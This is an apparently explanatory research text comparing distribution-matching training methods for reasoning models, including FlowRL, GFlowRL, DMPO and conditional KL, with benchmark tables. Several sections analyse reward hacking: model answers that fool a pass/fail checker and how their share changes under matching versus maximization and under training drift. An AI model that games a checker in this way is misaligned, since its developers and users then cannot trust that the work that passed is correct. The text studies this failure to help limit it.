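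| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column shows the results of choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model. On GSM8K, whose training problems also supplied the examples of typical answers, typicality and the reward model work slightly better together. On the other two sets, typicality alone works best.

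### Reasoning models that match a target

Since 2025, several research groups have trained reasoning models explicitly to match a distribution based on reward. They usually compare their methods with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each question and rewards each answer by how it compares with the others. Models trained with GRPO tend to settle on one way of solving a problem.

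Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a model towards the tilted distribution, with β = 1/15 in the notation used here. For each answer, the loss is

(ln Z + ln π(x) − ln a(x) − r(x)/β)²,

which is zero for every answer when π equals the tilted distribution. Z depends on the question and nobody can compute it exactly, so a small additional network learns to estimate it. On six sets of mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO.

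FlowRL describes its objective as matching rewards instead of maximizing them. But Korbak and colleagues proved that maximizing reward with a KL penalty has the same best policy when β is the same. FlowRL therefore differs from penalized PPO or GRPO in how strong the penalty is and how training estimates it. To keep training stable, FlowRL also divides the log probabilities by the length of the answer, which makes the target much sharper. If every answer is 1,000 tokens long, a factor of exp(r/β) becomes exp(1,000r/β).

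Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced FlowRL's estimate of Z with random numbers, and accuracy did not fall. Their own method computes Z from the group of answers that training has already drawn, and limits the influence of outliers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the averages over six sets of mathematics problems were:

| Method | Correct answers | Diversity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
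| Starting model | 23.0% | – |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random Z | 36.2% | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

A language model judged the diversity of the solutions. The gains are large, but the random-Z result makes it doubtful that FlowRL's gains came from matching the target accurately. In a simple test with a known target of three separate clusters, FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly and missed the clusters. Much of GFlowRL's advantage also depends on limiting outliers, and accuracy dropped to 37.0% without this step. GFlowRL does scale better than its predecessor, training stably on a model with 235 billion parameters on which FlowRL failed to converge.

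Two other groups have each called their method Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization, or DMPO. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term to GRPO that compares the answers within a group. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(r/β), and the loss is the squared difference between that target and the share implied by the model's own probabilities. They tested it on problems such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions of varying quality. Solution quality rose from 40.1% of a near-optimal solution with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO, and accuracy in mathematics rose by 2.0%.

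This target does not depend on the starting model, so two answers with the same reward get the same target share even if one was a thousand times rarer under that model. When a rare exploit appears in a group and earns the same reward as the honest answers, the added term therefore pushes its share towards theirs.

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in the words of a text in any order. Its method keeps the starting model in the target but minimizes KL(p, π) instead of KL(π, p). Both divergences are zero only when π equals p, but when the match is imperfect, KL(p, π) becomes very large if the model drops answers that the target includes. The paper suggests that the usual direction, KL(π, p), may lead to reward hacking because it lets a model settle on one kind of answer. The method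 raised accuracy by up to 39.6 percentage points over earlier training methods for such models.

### Answers that fool a pass/fail checker

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a program that marks each answer 1 or 0. The tilted distribution then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalization, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

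Suppose that a model solves a problem 30% of the time, fools the checker 3% of the time and fails 67% of the time. Exploits are 1 in 11 of the accepted answers, and that share stays the same whatever β is. As β shrinks towards zero, the model's answers approach 91% correct and 9% exploits. Exploits become about three times as common as before, which is the most they can increase, because the limit is 1 divided by the original pass rate of 33%. A maximizer has no such limit, since it earns full reward for any mixture of correct answers and exploits, including exploits alone.

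The limit does little to prevent exploits when real solutions are rare. If the model initially solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and exploits the checker nine times, 90% of its accepted answers are exploits, and matching the target perfectly will preserve that share.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning would ideally behave in the same way. If each update raises the reward as much as possible for a given penalty on leaving the current model, it multiplies the probability of every answer with the same reward by the same factor. In practice, models trained for a long time lose variety among their correct answers.

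### Why real training drifts

Random sampling is part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly trains on samples of its own answers, with every answer getting the same reward. On average, no answer becomes more or less likely. But each update has some sampling noise, and the errors build up because the next samples come from the changed model. The researchers prove that, under a condition on the shape of the updates, the variety of answers falls on average. It falls even if every answer gets a reward of −1, although training then pushes down hardest on the most common answers.

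In an extreme case, a model starts with two equally good answers at 50% each, draws ten answers per round and copies their proportions exactly. If it draws six of one and four of the other, the next round starts from 60% and 40%. Each answer's expected share stays at 50%, but the chance that two random answers differ falls by a tenth every round, from 50% at the start to about 6% after 20 rounds. Eventually all ten answers are the same, and the model never gives the other answer again.

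If 1 in 11 accepted answers is an exploit, a training run using this process has a 10 in 11 chance of removing the exploit and a 1 in 11 chance of leaving only the exploit. The average over many runs equals the result of ideal matching, but a developer usually has just one run. Real updates are much smaller, so the drift is slower. Drift also has other sources, such as rounding errors and the way changing one answer's probability in a neural network changes the probabilities of other answers.

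Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces the noise, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments it slowed the loss of variety. They also propose a narrower penalty, conditional KL, which penalizes the model only for changing the proportions among accepted answers. An ordinary KL penalty also discourages the shift from wrong answers to right ones that training is meant to produce. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, conditional KL preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty did, with higher accuracy. Models trained with no penalty did well on problems like those in training but collapsed on the hardest set.

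By the same logic, conditional KL should keep exploits near their original share of accepted answers. Huang and colleagues did not test this. Their main experiments measure variety, accuracy and the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. GFlowRL's main experiments measure accuracy and diversity, and the headline results for FlowRL and both versions of DMPO cover accuracy, solution quality or diversity. None of these results shows how often a checker accepted an exploit. A direct test would need a checker with a known flaw and a second, reliable one to count the exploits, much as Khattar and colleagues compared a faulty simulator with an accurate one.

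### The case for one good answer

Variety may not be valuable in itself. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that people who ask a question usually want one good answer. A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs only one correct proof to get full marks. There are a vast number of correct proofs if every difference in wording counts, and nobody needs a model to produce them in the same proportions as some expert.

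They apply this to learning from examples. The usual method is to make the expert's answers as likely as possible under the model, which amounts to matching the expert's distribution. This works if that distribution is simple enough to learn. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for marking answers comes from a known, finite list of candidates. There may be far more ways to distribute probability over correct answers than there are marking rules, and they prove that the usual method can then fail. Their method learns to answer almost as well as the expert. If the expert is flawless, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so squaring the number of rules only doubles the number of examples.

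This is a good argument against treating a matched distribution as the goal, but a weaker one against matching as a safeguard. The method succeeds by finding answers that the true marking rule accepts, whereas a KL penalty is meant for cases where the available rule is wrong. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that in translation or summarization people may care only about the single best output, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain a model is, and that the most probable output is often a poor one. The distribution matters even to someone who reads just one answer, because it determines the chance that the answer is an exploit. In the pass/fail example, that chance is 9% under ideal matching and could be anything up to 100% under maximization.
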